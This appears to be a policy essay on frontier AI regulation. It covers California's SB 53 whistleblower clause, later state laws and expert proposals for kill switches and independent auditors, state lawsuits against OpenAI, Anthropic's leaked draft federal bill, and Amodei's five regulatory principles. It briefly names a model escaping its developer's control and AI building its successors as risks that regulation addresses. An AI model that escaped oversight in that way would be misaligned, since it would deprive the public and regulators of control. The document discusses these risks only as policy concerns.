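SB 53 prohibits retaliation against any employee who reports a breach of the act, such as a company misleading the public about a risk or failing to disclose a serious incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this protection as the clause's major success because staff can now correct a company's claims about its safety framework, though only by going to the government. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform the board every quarter.

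When the danger breaks no law, the clause protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They need reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. Catastrophic means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The clause doesn't cover contractors, whom the companies often hire to test models.

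The Public Press concludes that the law does not protect people who warn of a danger before harm occurs. That seems too strong, since the definition of catastrophic risk that LawAI quotes covers a "foreseeable and material risk". But Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball", and an employee would still have to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. A company lawyer could dispute every step of that estimate.

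The clause protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the problem. It probably would not have helped Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and took his warning to the public. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had raised his concerns with people in authority at the company, which the law can protect, and with an outside researcher, which it does not cover. OpenAI says it fired him for mishandling information, so a court would have to decide which conversations led to his dismissal.

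The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating. A lawsuit is a greater risk to the employer, because the employee can seek damages and the employer bears the burden of proof. The clause does not mention threats to take back an employee's shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements contained. No case under the clause seems to have become public in its first eleven months. That does not show whether it works, because employees can report in confidence and a company may behave better when it knows they can.

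### The states and the White House accord

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face soon exposed a weakness in these laws because, as Thezvi notes, it would not have met California's threshold for deaths or damage. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) rested on older laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. Eight other states had already sued OpenAI to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. So far, general laws that no AI company helped to write have been more useful to prosecutors than the law written specifically for AI.

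California has begun to restore what SB 53 lost. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November he released recommendations from a panel of four experts, two of them professors and none from an AI company. The panel proposed compulsory testing by independent auditors, an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, and limits on using AI to design its successors.

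CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the panel wanted to protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, and to cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also suggested the state might choose each company's auditor. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep the companies happy to get more work. These are only proposals, and Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, benefits from announcing them, but they go much further than anything a company had drafted.

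A weak state law can become a model for other states as easily as a strong one. The Public Press reports that, after lobbying by OpenAI and a political group funded partly by its president, New York's governor tried to replace the state's RAISE Act with text almost entirely from SB 53. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some of its tougher provisions, which take effect in January 2027. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for AI whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

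The federal government has mostly tried to prevent frontier AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules in court. The White House later considered a formal government review of new models and then made it voluntary, according to Alberto's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. The accord Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord added little to its commitments. The accord may have changed more for Meta and xAI, if they comply.

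### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft's duties, including testing, public reports, regular outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. The draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

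Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users from blocking the model, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking it. Commerce could not set new standards as the technology changed. The draft would also override parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

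Lawyers differed in how harshly they judged the draft bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said other leading developers had not offered as much. He thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on government rule-making and emergency shutdowns, but better on auditors' access to information. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that the bill would probably make restricting a dangerous model harder for a court than it is now. Their readings broadly support Rob Wiblin's complaint about the draft.

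Anthropic had reasons besides profit to fear a strong federal regulator. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in February, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might limit powers a hostile president could abuse. But the same limits would protect every other developer, including those Anthropic considers reckless.

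Within days Anthropic promised to revise the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said it already let a court halt a model's internal use, which earlier rules had not covered, and that the company had taken its risk thresholds from California law. Wiener had accepted a high threshold as a compromise in 2025, and the draft made it the starting point for a national rule.

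### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a much stronger law, listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. The government or its approved evaluators would test models and audit developers. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, and regulators could stop a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

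| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | The government does the testing or approves those who do |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Authorities can block training, internal use or release through a clear procedure |
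| AI that helps build its successor | Some provisions on automated research, but no compulsory wait | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators can extend |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States can go further in most areas |

These principles would require Anthropic to do much more than it does now. The compulsory wait would be at least four times as long as the 14 days it is trying voluntarily, and outsiders could block it from training a model. A law would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for weakening its pledge to pause, because its competitors would have to stop under the same conditions. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the new rules.

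But Amodei calls the principles "an early outline", and they are not yet a bill. In October Cimino said the company was still working out whether some of Amodei's ideas on pacing could become legislation. Thezvi doubts that anyone can write risk-report rules that a reluctant company couldn't satisfy on paper alone. Others think the plan is too weak however it is worded. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

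### Is it regulatory capture?

Since October 2025, David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026, has accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and admitted no new major carrier in 40 years. It argues that audits would similarly protect the leading AI companies, because large firms can easily pay for them and start-ups cannot.

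This describes the existing AI laws badly. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic points to such exemptions when it answers Sacks. Meta, which by Townhall's own figures made over $60 billion in profit last year, could easily afford an audit. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut models down could hurt Meta more, because nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

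The charge fits the October draft better, for nearly the opposite reason. The draft would have protected Anthropic more by replacing stricter state rules with federal ones that were hard to enforce than by burdening small competitors. The tobacco companies made a similar bargain in 1965, although Anthropic offered far more disclosure than a one-line warning on a cigarette packet. Sacks noticed the contradiction in November and, according to Freedom Bunker, asked whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". But Sacks also dislikes the stronger version, and has compared federal testing of models to queuing at the department that issues driving licences.

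His more specific complaint is that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Evaluators with such ties might reach honest conclusions and still leave the public unsure whether to believe them. California's panel suggested that the state license auditors and assign them to companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects that this only moves the problem, since nobody would be watching the officials. Courts and published reasons for the officials' decisions could restrain them somewhat, which is better than letting companies choose their own auditors.

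### Policy staff and public work

Some people in the AI safety movement object instead that company policy teams recruit people who might otherwise work for governments or independent groups, and that these teams' proposals don't attract the suspicion that other industries' lobbying does. Even sincere staff learn not to propose what their managers would veto. Legislators who start from a company's policy argue over its details and may never consider options the company left out.

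Some government officials move to AI companies. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion article, names Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly among the former Biden administration officials Anthropic has recruited. Kelly was the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute. Two examples do not show how much talent government has lost, and people also move the other way. Paul Christiano left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to join the same institute.

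The October dispute is better evidence. Lawyers and writers at small independent organisations read the draft within days, explained its faults in public, and got a promise to change it. Anthropic's staff may have objected too, but nobody outside the company knows. An employee who disliked the draft would have needed to persuade managers who had already approved it, while Bullock and Calvin could address Congress and the press directly. Company policy staff know things about the models that outsiders need, so legislators would lose something by ignoring them. But legislators can hear their advice without letting the company write the first draft.

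Anthropic answers its critics by pointing to its record of supporting laws that bind it, including its endorsement of SB 53 when no other large developer would endorse the bill, and Amodei's public opposition in 2025 to a federal ban on state AI laws. Anthropic was already doing most of what SB 53 required. Opposing the ban probably did more good, because it helped keep open the possibility of stricter laws. The October draft would then have partly closed off that possibility. Anthropic's staff could press for the next draft to include the 60-day wait and the power to stop a model, since their chief executive has now publicly asked for both.
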